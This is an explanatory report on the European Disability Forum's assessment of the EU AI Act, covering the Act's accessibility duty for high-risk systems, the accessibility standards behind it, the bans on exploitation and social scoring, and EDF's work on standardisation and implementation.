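# The European Disability Forum on the EU AI Act: its assessment of the final law and its work on implementation

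## What the European Disability Forum asked for and how it judged the AI Act

The European Disability Forum (EDF) is an independent non-governmental organisation run by persons with disabilities and their families. It brings together organisations of persons with disabilities from across Europe and speaks for about 100 million Europeans. Since 2021 it has worked on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did so on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

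The European Disability Forum's *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) starts from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), a treaty that binds both the EU and its member states. Article 5 obliges them to protect persons with disabilities from discrimination, Article 9 to ensure equal access to information and communications technologies, and Article 22 to respect their privacy. Under Article 4(3), they must also consult persons with disabilities, through their representative organisations, on policies that concern them.

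### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI by the risk that its use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, with stricter rules for higher risks. In *A guide to monitor implementation in your country*, EDF's AI policy officer, Kave Noori (2025), describes four tiers. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and exploiting a person's disability. High-risk systems may go on the market but carry strict duties. A system is high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or deciding on benefits (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I). The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is transparency, which means telling people that they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content. Most other AI, such as spam filters and film recommendations, carries almost no duties.

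General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter of the Act and can be used in products of any risk tier. The tiers also overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must still be told they are talking to a machine.

Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a benefits office. EDF's early papers call deployers "users", as the Commission's proposal did. Anyone with a complaint will deal with two kinds of national body. The market surveillance authority checks AI systems against the Act, receives complaints and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover for a banned practice. A fundamental rights authority, such as an equality body, can demand information about high-risk systems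 under Article 77. If that information is not enough to establish whether a system violates someone's rights, the fundamental rights authority can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models.

### EDF's demands, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's proposal contained no binding rule on accessibility, meaning design that lets persons with disabilities use a product or service on an equal basis with others. It mentioned accessibility only as a commitment that providers of lower-risk AI could make in voluntary codes of conduct. EDF called this paternalistic because it left a right under the CRPD to the goodwill of companies. EDF asked for mandatory accessibility requirements for all AI systems and their manuals, whatever the risk level, in line with the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive that sets such requirements for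 listed products and services.

EDF's main argument was that poor access is itself dangerous. A passenger with a disability is at risk if they cannot operate the controls that allow human oversight of a self-driving car. So is someone who cannot read the instructions for shutting down a malfunctioning smart appliance, which the Act would normally treat as low-risk. Inaccessible development tools would also keep experts with disabilities out of jobs in AI.

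EDF also wanted to ban most of the uses that Annex III lists as high-risk: AI that determines access to education, employment, essential services and benefits; most police uses; and most uses in migration and asylum. It made exceptions for tasks such as ranking emergency calls, detecting deepfakes and checking travel documents. EDF said in its position paper that personality tests and video-interview software such as HireVue had already discriminated against job candidates with disabilities. Candidates often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, so they can hardly invoke the EU directive against discrimination at work.

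EDF also wanted a ban on emotion recognition outside research and assistive technology. It wrote that no scientific evidence supports the claims made for the technology. The review it cited, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, is milder. It found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that a scowl often means something else. Facial movements are therefore still a poor basis for judging an individual's emotions, and are likely to be a worse one for people whose disability affects how their face moves.

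On enforcement, EDF asked for human rights impact assessments before a high-risk system goes into use, outside checks instead of self-assessment by providers, and a right to complain that civil society organisations could exercise on people's behalf. It wanted the same rules to apply to AI that EU companies export. EDF thought all this belonged in the AI Act because other EU law offered too little protection. Outside employment, the EU had no general law against disability discrimination. EDF also read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as allowing organisations to process the data of people who are "legally incapable of giving consent", which would expose many people under guardianship. This overstated the problem, because the clause covers only processing that protects someone's vital interests.

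EDF campaigned with other organisations. It helped to draft the November 2021 statement in which 115 organisations asked the EU to put fundamental rights first, as Statewatch reported in *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. In April 2022 it joined eight digital rights and civil liberties groups, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights (EDRi), in a paper on accessibility. The European Disability Forum's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) addressed which requirements an accessible AI system would have to meet. The European Accessibility Act already lists requirements for digital products and services, and its Article 24 provides for their use in other EU laws, as had happened in the EU's new rules on rail passengers' rights. The nine groups therefore asked for the AI Act to refer to the European Accessibility Act, and they criticised the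 proposal for placing no accessibility duties on deployers.

EDF's board repeated the demands in a resolution of 1 April 2023. On 8 May, three days before the planned committee vote, EDF called on members of the European Parliament to include accessibility obligations, according to Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023). In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, EDF's staff recalled that the lead negotiators agreed to mandatory accessibility for high-risk AI only "about 3 days before the vote".

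The European Disability Forum (EDF) was disappointed with the position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, EDF objected that the accessibility duty and the right to an explanation covered only high-risk systems. It argued that a system politicians class as medium or low risk can become high-risk for a person who cannot use it. EDF also criticised Parliament for not banning the profiling of people in asylum and migration procedures, and for giving a right to complain to individuals but not to public interest organisations. It welcomed Parliament's full ban on remote biometric recognition, which identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, but the full ban was dropped in negotiations with the Council.

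### The verdict on the final text

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. In *AI Act agreement: partial win on accessibility*, the European Disability Forum (EDF) welcomed the duty for high-risk systems but said that the deal did not go far enough to fully protect human rights. EDF's president, Yannis Vardakastanis, said that the Act dealt with human rights less comprehensively than EDF had hoped and called on the EU "to close this gap with future initiatives".

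The full legal text was not yet public at that point. A more detailed verdict followed on 3 April 2024 in a joint statement, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), which AlgorithmWatch and EDF both published. Noori was one of its eleven contributors, alongside staff of Amnesty International, Access Now, EDRi and other groups. The statement is based on the text of 6 March 2024, so it cites the accessibility clause as Article 16(ja), which became Article 16(l) in the published law.

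The table sets EDF's main demands beside the final articles. Its last column draws on the joint statement, Noori's toolkit and EDF's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a web page on the adopted law.

| What EDF asked for | What the Act contains | EDF's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Binding accessibility for all AI | Article 16(l): binding accessibility for high-risk systems | A partial win; the duty should also cover lower-risk and general-purpose AI |
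| AI that respects self-determination | Article 5(1)(b): a ban on exploiting vulnerability due to disability, age or social or economic situation | Helps people keep control over their lives, but the threshold is very high |
| Accessible information about AI | Article 50(5): notices about chatbots and AI-made content must meet accessibility requirements | Listed among the Act's provisions for persons with disabilities, without objection |
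| Transparency about AI in use | Article 71: a public database of high-risk systems, itself accessible under 71(6) | Valuable, but police and migration entries are closed to the public |
| Duties instead of voluntary promises | Article 95(2)(e): voluntary codes of conduct, which can address harm to persons with disabilities | Lower-risk tools need not be accessible unless another law requires it |
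| A ban on emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions | Article 5: a ban in workplaces and education only | Police and migration authorities may still use it |
| Impact assessments before use | Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessments by certain deployers | Won, but possibly too weak to prevent harm |

Article 50(5) is a clearer gain than EDF's publicity suggests. In 2021 EDF noticed that the proposal mentioned accessible notices only in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that creates no duties by itself. The final law puts the requirement in an article.

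The impact assessments are a weaker result. AlgorithmWatch, EDF and their partners pointed out that deployers must list the risks to people and say what they will do if harm occurs, but do not have to prevent those risks or judge whether they are acceptable. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers also dropped the duty to involve outside groups, which would have given disability organisations a formal role in the assessments.

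The same coalition criticised a filter that lawmakers added to the high-risk category. A provider whose product falls under Annex III can conclude that the product is not high-risk, as long as the provider registers it and documents the reasons. The accessibility requirement in Article 16(l) then no longer applies to that product.

The coalition was too pessimistic when it wrote that public interest organisations could not complain to national authorities. Article 85 lets any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement complain, and an association is normally a legal person. However, the Act does not expressly give organisations the right to complain on an individual's behalf, which EDF had asked for in 2021.

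The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) judged the text more harshly. In *Historic Moment as the EU Parliament adopts the first ever piece of legislation*, it listed recitals that mention the risk of discrimination in education, recruitment and credit scoring, but found no concrete action on that risk in the articles. This is only partly right, because these uses carry all the duties of the high-risk tier. But EUD is right that Article 10, which covers the data developers use to train and test high-risk systems, does not require those data to reflect the diversity of disability.

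### Policing, borders and the right to an explanation

The largest gaps that EDF and its allies named concern state power, and emotion recognition is the clearest example. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have banned its use by employers, schools, police and migration authorities. The final ban covers only employers and schools, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. EDRi called this illogical in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* because the ban leaves out the most harmful uses. Noori writes that persons with disabilities who are also migrants may therefore still face the technology.

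Parliament's text also contained a full ban on live facial recognition in public spaces, but the final Act has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for victims of crimes such as trafficking, to avert an attack or a threat to life, and to find suspects of listed serious crimes. The joint statement warns that this opens the way to legalising such uses for the first time in the EU. Noori's toolkit specifies that the Act itself does not authorise any police force to use the technology. A national law must do that, and any country may ban it completely, so the decision now lies with the parliaments of EDF members' own countries.

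The Act does not ban the retrospective version, in which police search recorded footage. EDF had objected in 2021 that such footage can reveal a person's disability without their knowledge. During the 2023 negotiations, it also warned that facial recognition fails more often for people whose disability affects their appearance, though it gave no figures. *AI Act and disability-centred policy*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that police and security systems may mistake an assistive device for a weapon.

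EDF had asked for a ban on most uses of AI in migration and obtained high-risk status for some. It was particularly worried about software that assesses whether a traveller poses a "health risk", since this could easily count a disability against an asylum seeker. According to the joint statement, the high-risk list omits fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration, and the EU's large migration databases do not have to comply until 2030.

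Outsiders will find it hard to check any of this. The European Commission's official text, *Article 71*, makes the database of high-risk systems public except for a closed section with the entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A disability organisation that suspects a border agency of using a discriminatory system cannot look it up. Private deployers do not have to register, so the public section will show which hiring tools are on the market but not which employers use them.

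Systems used solely for national security fall outside the Act, even when a private company runs them. Noori presents this as a limit on the EU's powers, since national security is the member states' responsibility. The coalition answered that neither the EU treaties nor the case law of the EU's Court of Justice justifies such a broad exemption, and that governments should have to justify each exception. Both see a danger that a government can invoke national security to escape every safeguard, from the impact assessment to the rules on discrimination.

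EDF complained in June 2023 that the right to an explanation covered only high-risk systems, so a person might never learn whether another system had discriminated against them. The final right is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which is high-risk under Annex I. Researchers at AlgoSoc expect the right to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent. It could still help a person whose benefit claim or job application fails, because the deployer must explain what part the AI system played and the main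 elements of the decision.

### Risk categories or rights

Several of these disputes stem from the law's design. EDF's digital rights allies, including Access Now, argued from 2021 that the EU should regulate AI based on rights instead of risks. Noori applies this argument to disability. Politicians fixed the risk categories in advance, by type of use, and the duties that apply to a system depend on its category, regardless of whom it affects. Two sorts of harm can therefore fall outside the rules.

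Cumulative harm is the effect of many small acts of discrimination. A worker with a disability may face inadequate workplace adjustments, biased hiring and few chances of promotion, and end up in long-term unemployment even though no single step looks serious. Intersectional discrimination occurs when several characteristics act together. Racialised women with disabilities may lose promotions or pay in ways that a check for race, gender or disability alone would not reveal.

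Noori's examples come from working life, where the Act is comparatively strict because it classes software for hiring and promotion as high-risk. But its duties apply to each system separately, so a provider who tests for bias does not have to consider how other employers' systems have treated the same applicant. The argument is stronger for tools in the low-risk or general-purpose categories, which include many that persons with disabilities rely on, such as speech generators, image description and voice control. These categories reflect the risk to an average user, and the risk may be much greater for a person who depends on the tool. Article 5(1)(b) is one of the few provisions whose test is based on the person's own situation.

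Lawmakers graded the rules to keep them proportionate. Under Recital 26, which García Majado (2025) quotes in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, rules should match "the intensity and scope of the risks" of AI systems. According to EDF's summary, the Commission also argued that clear and predictable rules would give companies the confidence to invest. A list of uses serves that purpose well because a company can read it before building anything. An open-ended test of effects on rights would protect more people in principle, but leave companies and regulators less certain in advance which systems it covered.

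EDF never rejected the risk-based method outright. In an April 2023 resolution, its board welcomed the decision to regulate AI by risk category, and most of the bans EDF proposed would have moved uses from one category to another. It departed from the method mainly on accessibility, which it wanted at every risk level. The argument that obligations should be proportionate to risk does not fully answer that demand, because EDF argues that lawmakers underestimated the risk.

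Noori concludes that the Act is what EDF's members have to work with, and that their job is "to make the most of it". The toolkit advises them to contact both kinds of national authority and offer their expertise, search the public database for systems used in their country, and collect testimonies about systems that fail. It also recommends that they help people use the right to an explanation and watch for national laws that would let public bodies use AI for benefit decisions or surveillance.

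## The accessibility duty for high-risk systems and the standards behind it

EDF called the accessibility duty a partial win. *Article 16*(l) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems meet accessibility requirements "in accordance with" two directives. *Directive (EU) 2016/2102*, the Web Accessibility Directive, covers the websites and mobile apps of public sector bodies. *Directive (EU) 2019/882*, the European Accessibility Act, has applied to the products and services it lists since June 2025. The duty falls only on providers, so an employer or benefits office that buys an inaccessible system does not breach Article 16(l), although it may breach other laws. The duty starts in December 2027 for Annex III systems and in August 2028 for those under Annex I.

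Recital 80 of the AI Act gives the reasons for the duty, citing the EU's obligations under the CRPD and universal design, which means designing a product from the start so that people with different abilities can use it. The recital says providers should ensure "full compliance" with accessibility requirements and build the necessary measures into the design as far as possible. A company developing hiring software should therefore test it with screen readers during development instead of producing a separate version after a complaint. The recital is not binding, but courts can use it to interpret Article 16(l).

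The duty's position in the Act weakens it. It is in Article 16, which belongs to Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, while the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy are in Section 2. The conformity assessment, which a system must pass before it goes on the market, covers only Section 2, as does the provider's obligation to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. A provider could therefore complete the AI Act's assessment without anyone checking accessibility, unless the product is also on the European Accessibility Act's list and goes through that law's checks. Enforcement will depend largely on complaints and inspections after the sale, though Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover for breaches of Article 16.

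### Does the duty cover every high-risk system?

The phrase "in accordance with" could mean that every high-risk system must meet the directives' requirements, or that only systems the directives already cover must do so. The difference is large because most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, exam monitoring and border checks, are not on the European Accessibility Act's list of products and services.

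The law firm Hogan Lovells takes the narrow view in *EU AI Act*, writing that the requirements apply where a high-risk system falls within the scope of EU accessibility law. Its examples are consumer devices, self-service terminals, transport booking, consumer banking and e-commerce. On this view, software that assesses creditworthiness inside a bank's consumer app would be covered, but software that ranks job applicants for a private employer would not. The view has some support, because the directives' requirements have their own scope and exemptions, and lawmakers could have stated that they were extending the requirements.

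Noori takes the broad view and tells EDF's members that high-risk systems must be accessible to everyone. The wording of Article 16 supports this. Point (l) refers to "the high-risk AI system" without qualification, whereas point (e), on keeping logs, applies only to logs under the provider's control. The narrow reading would also make point (l) largely repeat existing law, although point (l) would still bind the suppliers of public bodies, while the Web Accessibility Directive binds only the bodies themselves.

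Article 24(2) of the European Accessibility Act also supports the broad reading. Under it, any product or service whose features meet the directive's requirements counts as meeting the accessibility obligations in other EU laws, whether or not the product is on the list. The broad reading is therefore better, but not certain. A provider could defend the narrow one, and no court has ruled on the question because the duty does not yet apply.

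### How a provider shows compliance

Harmonised standards set out the detailed technical specifications that the AI Act and the two directives leave out. The European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then decides whether to publish a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. Once a reference is published, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

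Noori names two standards that providers can use. One, EN 301 549, sets requirements for digital products and services, including websites, apps, software, documents and ticket machines. Its requirements for web content come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard. The 2021 version, V3.2.1, gives a presumption of conformity with the Web Accessibility Directive. According to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026), the standards organisations published its successor, V4.1.1, on 2 September 2026. The new version moves from WCAG 2.1 to WCAG 2.2 and adds an annex linking its clauses to the European Accessibility Act.

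The Authority expects the reference to appear in the Official Journal on 16 December 2026 and writes that the standard will then become "legally binding". That term is imprecise, because a company may still comply in another way, although it then has to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity. The European Disability Forum welcomed the new version in *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*, commenting that companies now have "no more excuses".

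The standard EN 17161 describes how an organisation can identify the needs of different users, involve them and manage accessibility throughout its work. This fits recital 80's call for accessibility by design, but following the process does not prove that a particular product is accessible. EN 17161 is not yet a harmonised standard. EDF had expected the revised version by September 2025, but CEN-CENELEC's *Inclusivity and Accessibility* still lists the revision as work for 2026.

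The AI Act's own harmonised standards will probably not help with accessibility. Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity covers the requirements in Section 2 and the duties for general-purpose models, so it leaves out Article 16. One paragraph does mention Section 3. It requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I, and such a standard could in principle include accessibility. But the Commission's current request for AI standards covers only Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43.

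The presumption of conformity with Article 16(l) therefore comes through the accessibility directives. Under Article 25 of the European Accessibility Act, a standard adopted for that law can also support compliance with accessibility obligations in other EU laws. This matters most for systems the directive does not list, and it makes the publication expected in December important for AI providers too.

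### Two examples, and the gap outside the high-risk tier

EDF's main remaining objection is that the Act imposes no accessibility duty on general-purpose or minimal-risk AI. The two directives partly address this because they apply regardless of the Act's risk categories. How much protection they give depends on the product and on who offers it.

A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, so its provider must meet the accessibility duty in Article 16(l). On the broad reading, the chatbot must work with screen readers. If it interviews people by voice, it must also offer an alternative, because the European Accessibility Act requires one wherever a product uses speech. On the narrow reading, the obligation depends on the employer. A city council that puts the chatbot on its website must make it accessible under the Web Accessibility Directive. A private company has no such obligation,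 since the European Accessibility Act does not cover recruitment. The company would still have to provide reasonable accommodation, such as an interview with a person, under the EU directive on equal treatment at work. But this is an adjustment for an individual applicant, who usually has to disclose a disability to get it.

An accessible chatbot can still be unfair. An applicant with a speech impairment may be able to operate every control yet receive a low score because the developers trained the system on speech from people without such impairments. The data rules in Article 10 cover this problem, and checking the chatbot against EN 301 549 would not reveal it.

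A consumer app that describes images to blind users is normally not high-risk, so Article 16(l) does not apply to it. The European Accessibility Act covers smartphones and their operating systems, so it would cover an image description function that a manufacturer builds into a phone. It does not list separate apps. If the developer sells subscriptions in the app, the sale counts as e-commerce and the steps for buying one must be accessible, but this requirement probably does not extend to the image description itself. Service providers with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are exempt even from this requirement. If a public body publishes the app, the Web Accessibility Directive applies. Otherwise, EU law may not require the app's central function to be accessible.

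A developer whose customers are blind has a strong commercial reason to support screen readers anyway. That reason is weaker for a company whose general-purpose chatbot is designed for everyone, even though blind people may use it for the same task. EDF's objection is most convincing for these chatbots. The objection is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no buttons or menus until someone builds a product around it. A duty on models would have to address what the model does, such as whether the web pages it writes work with a screen reader or how well it understands unusual speech, and neither directive was written with that in mind.

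### EDF's work on accessibility standards

The people who write the standards decide much of what accessibility means in practice. For example, the European Accessibility Act requires companies to provide product information in an understandable way, and the European Disability Forum (EDF) points out that the standards will have to define "understandable". EDF follows six standards, including EN 301 549 and EN 17161, that the Commission requested for the two accessibility directives. It also supports technical experts who present its positions in the drafting committees.

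The European Disability Forum (EDF) has long complained about its lack of influence in European standardisation. Its *EDF feedback on the European Commission's proposal to amend Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (2022), which concerns the law governing that process, gives two examples from the history of the standard EN 301 549. At a 2013 meeting, EDF and the Commission objected to a passage on real-time text, which lets people read a message while the other person types it. The chair replied that both were observers and that their objections would not count towards consensus. In May 2020, ETSI decided to take the standard to the international level before the Commission had issued its request for the European Accessibility Act. EDF, the consumer organisation ANEC and a third group voted against, but their votes carried a weight of 0.18%.

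Cost is another obstacle. National standards bodies often charge for taking part in their committees, and many standards are expensive to buy. In 2022, EDF noted that the standard on accessible buildings cost €187 before tax in Belgium, although public money had helped pay for its development. Persons with disabilities also face inaccessible documents and meetings.

In 2022 the Commission proposed that only national standards bodies should take important decisions in the European standards organisations, which would reduce companies' direct influence. EDF welcomed this as a first step but argued that the national bodies shut out disability organisations too, and that multinational companies can act through their national offices. It asked for common rules for national bodies: accessible procedures, reasonable accommodation and funding for experts, equal voting rights, a balance between industry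 and civil society, and free access to harmonised standards. It also called for a full revision of the regulation or, failing that, a new way of writing standards that support EU law.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) has obtained part of what it asked for. The Commission's request for the European Accessibility Act standards included accessibility and reasonable accommodation in the European committees. But in its *EDF statement on European Commission's draft standardisation request*, EDF regretted that these conditions did not extend to national bodies and that the Commission had dropped free access for non-profit organisations. Access has since improved because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

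EDF advises its members to join their country's mirror committee, the group that agrees the national position on a European standard. National bodies submit comments and vote on adoption, so an organisation can have more influence there than as an observer in Brussels. The advice is sound, but it sends members to committees whose fees and barriers EDF criticises. EDF therefore also suggests working with consumer organisations and technical experts.

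### The AI standards and the Ombudsman's inquiry

A different committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), writes the standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC set it up in 2021, and it covers topics such as data, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. It does not deal with Article 16(l), but its standards will affect how providers test for bias against persons with disabilities.

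Work on the standards is late. On 30 October 2025, a standard on quality management became the first draft to reach public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Standardisation of the AI Act*, which reproduces a European Commission web page. In February 2026, the Commission wrote that it had not yet published a reference to any AI Act standard in the Official Journal. It was considering guidance to fill the gap.

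EDF has no documented direct role in JTC 21. Its description of its standards work lists only accessibility standards. The groups the Commission names as active in the committee include ANEC, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, but not EDF. The standardisation regulation provides for EU funding for organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and social interests, but has no separate category for disability. EDF's closest link to the committee is ANEC, which works with EDF on standards and has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups.

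Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, has criticised JTC 21 on grounds similar to those EDF raises about standardisation in general. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) drew on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standard-setting and described civil society as outnumbered and underfunded beside companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and balance interests better.

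The Commission replied that draft standards and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence against industry dominance, because the Commission holds no official statistics and "independent" experts may include consultants who work for companies.

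The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.

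The European Commission may consider EDF's demands in the planned review of the standardisation regulation. In *Enhancing the strategy for the rights of persons with disabilities* (2026), published in May, it promised to look into ways of improving the participation of persons with disabilities and making standards more accessible, but it did not commit to voting rights or funding.

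## Commission guidance, codes and the Advisory Forum

The AI Act leaves much of its detail to documents that the Commission publishes later. Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets an article, and codes of practice describe how companies can show they comply. Neither binds the courts, but companies and national authorities will usually start from them. EDF has mostly explained these documents to its members, and its own contributions to them are harder to trace.

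### EDF's guides for national organisations

*A disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence Act* (Noori, 2024, updated October 2025) explains the new law to national disability organisations and suggests how they could influence its application. Besides its advice on complaints and explanations, the guide recommends that members ask education authorities for guidelines on AI and campaign for a right to appeal against decisions based on software that detects AI-written work. A US university had disciplined a student who used Grammarly, a writing aid that also helps people with dyslexia, after its software flagged the student's work as AI-written. The guide also advises members to offer their expertise when companies test high-risk systems in real conditions, and to make sure they are paid for it.

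Noori explains bias using Pranav Narayanan Venkit and Shomir Wilson's 2021 study of software that scores how negative a sentence is. "My neighbour is a tall person" scored 0. Replacing "tall" with "blind" changed the score to −0.50, and replacing it with "mentally handicapped" changed it to −0.10. A hate speech filter that removed everything below −0.30 would delete a blind person's description of themselves and leave the offensive term online.

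Noori urges members to press for accessibility experts in the market surveillance authorities, because most authorities will probably lack such expertise at first. The Act supports this request only indirectly, since Article 70 requires staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and existing legal requirements, but does not mention accessibility. The request is still one of the most useful in the guide, because the conformity assessment before sale does not cover accessibility, and an inspector who cannot test a system with a screen reader may never discover that it breaches Article 16(l).

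National organisations have little money for this work. At the launch of the first guide, Mia Ahlgren of the Swedish Disability Rights Federation warned them not to overstretch themselves and called for more funding, according to the European Disability Forum's *How to advocate for disability-inclusive AI*. EDF's Dutch member, Ieder(in), had taken part at lower cost by answering a public consultation on algorithmic decisions jointly with two digital rights organisations. It reported that the authorities then considered action on disability.

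The second edition added the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system and general-purpose models. It also covered the code of practice for those models and draft guidance on reporting serious incidents. It corrected the first edition's mistake of treating general-purpose AI as another name for the limited-risk tier.

Both editions also give conflicting dates for the high-risk rules: August 2026 in some places and August 2027 in the timeline. In the 2024 Regulation, the August 2026 date applied to Annex III uses such as hiring, and the August 2027 date applied to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The 2026 amendments have since replaced both dates. In *The AI Act in 2026*, its announcement of a November webinar, the European Disability Forum promised a new edition covering the changed timeline.

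The guides also state that developers must carry out fundamental rights impact assessments and consult groups such as disability organisations. Article 27 instead places the duty on certain deployers: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Under recital 96, deployers "could" involve affected groups, so consultation is optional. An organisation worried about a benefits system would need to ask the benefits office for its assessment, not the software company. A private employer that uses hiring software normally does not have to carry out an assessment. Noori's practical advice to members to approach public authorities, banks and insurers is more accurate than the explanation.

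The AI Office must produce a template for these assessments. Noori first expected it in early 2025, but it had still not appeared by October 2025. The guide recommends that members persuade governments to support templates drafted by human rights organisations, so that the assessment does not become a formality.

Milla Vidina of Equinet said at the first guide's launch that a complaint under Article 85 must come from an identifiable "affected party", but the article contains no such condition.

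### The ban on exploiting a disability

The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025. They include an interpretation of Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Noori sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
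2. The system exploits a vulnerability of one of the protected groups.
3. This materially distorts a person's behaviour, which means that it has a strong effect on what the person does.
4. The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm to that person or someone else.

There must also be a causal link between the exploitation, the change in behaviour and the harm.

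One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot for people with intellectual disabilities that influences them to buy expensive medical products. The first condition is easy to prove once a company offers the chatbot in the EU. The second requires the chatbot to take advantage of the users' difficulty in judging what it tells them; their having a disability is not enough. The third is met if they buy products they would not otherwise have bought. The fourth depends on how much the person spends and what they can afford. Losing a month's income would probably be significant harm, while one cheap and useless purchase would not.

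An authority can act before anyone loses money, because likely harm is enough. It does not have to prove that the company intended to exploit anyone, because the article covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so.

If the chatbot makes no misleading claims but its payment screen is so confusing that users order products by mistake, they may lose just as much money. But Noori explains that an inaccessible or poorly designed interface is not exploitation under this rule, so the users would have to rely on accessibility or consumer law. The distinction follows from the word "exploits" in the article. It will be difficult to apply when a company knows that a screen confuses people with intellectual disabilities and keeps it because it increases sales.

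Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone against subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Noori expects it to be the main protection for many persons with disabilities. A wheelchair user is not necessarily easier to deceive than anyone else, so a deceptive system that harms them would usually fall under 5(1)(a). If a technique works on the general public but harms a person with a disability more, 5(1)(a) still applies, and the person's vulnerability helps to show how serious the harm is. Article 5(1)(b) applies when the system targets the vulnerability itself and, unlike 5(1)(a), does not require evidence that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

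The guidelines narrowed what EDF had expected from the ban. In the first guide, Noori gave three hypothetical examples of exploitation: a health assistant that exaggerates the risks of a chronic illness to sell unnecessary treatment, a voice assistant that presses a person with limited mobility to buy premium services, and a pharmacy website that charges customers more because of their disability. The second guide uses the Commission's examples instead.

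Under the guidelines, it is doubtful whether the ban would cover the voice assistant. They describe the protected groups as having "more limited capacity to recognise or resist" manipulation, and limited mobility does not make manipulation harder to recognise. A person who needs the assistant to lock the front door might find manipulation harder to resist, but an unnecessary subscription would often fall short of the significant harm the ban requires. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

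The guidance on social scoring may affect more people, because it concerns benefits and public services. One example of a prohibited practice is a labour agency deciding who gets help finding work partly on the basis of chronic illness or addiction, when these have no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation. Noori applies the same reasoning to disability benefits. An authority may use AI to assess a claim from medical and social service files, which is high-risk but lawful, but it may not reduce someone's mobility support because of their drinking history.

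This test offers little protection against the use of intrusive but relevant data. The European Disability Forum's *What EDF achieved in Artificial Intelligence (AI) policy in 2025* describes how Noori told members of the European Parliament about reports that social workers had timed a person's bathroom use to calculate their daily support. If an AI system used such timings, they would be relevant to the decision, so the ban on social scoring would probably not apply.

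The guidelines also limit the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The ban covers emotions inferred from faces, voices and other biometric data, but not from written text. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, an exclusion that could matter as much as the ban to workers with a chronic illness. An employer could therefore use AI to detect tiredness without breaching the ban, although data protection and equality law would still apply.

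### Codes of practice and codes of conduct

The general-purpose AI code of practice of 10 July 2025 is voluntary and has three chapters. The transparency chapter covers model documentation, and the copyright chapter covers compliance with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

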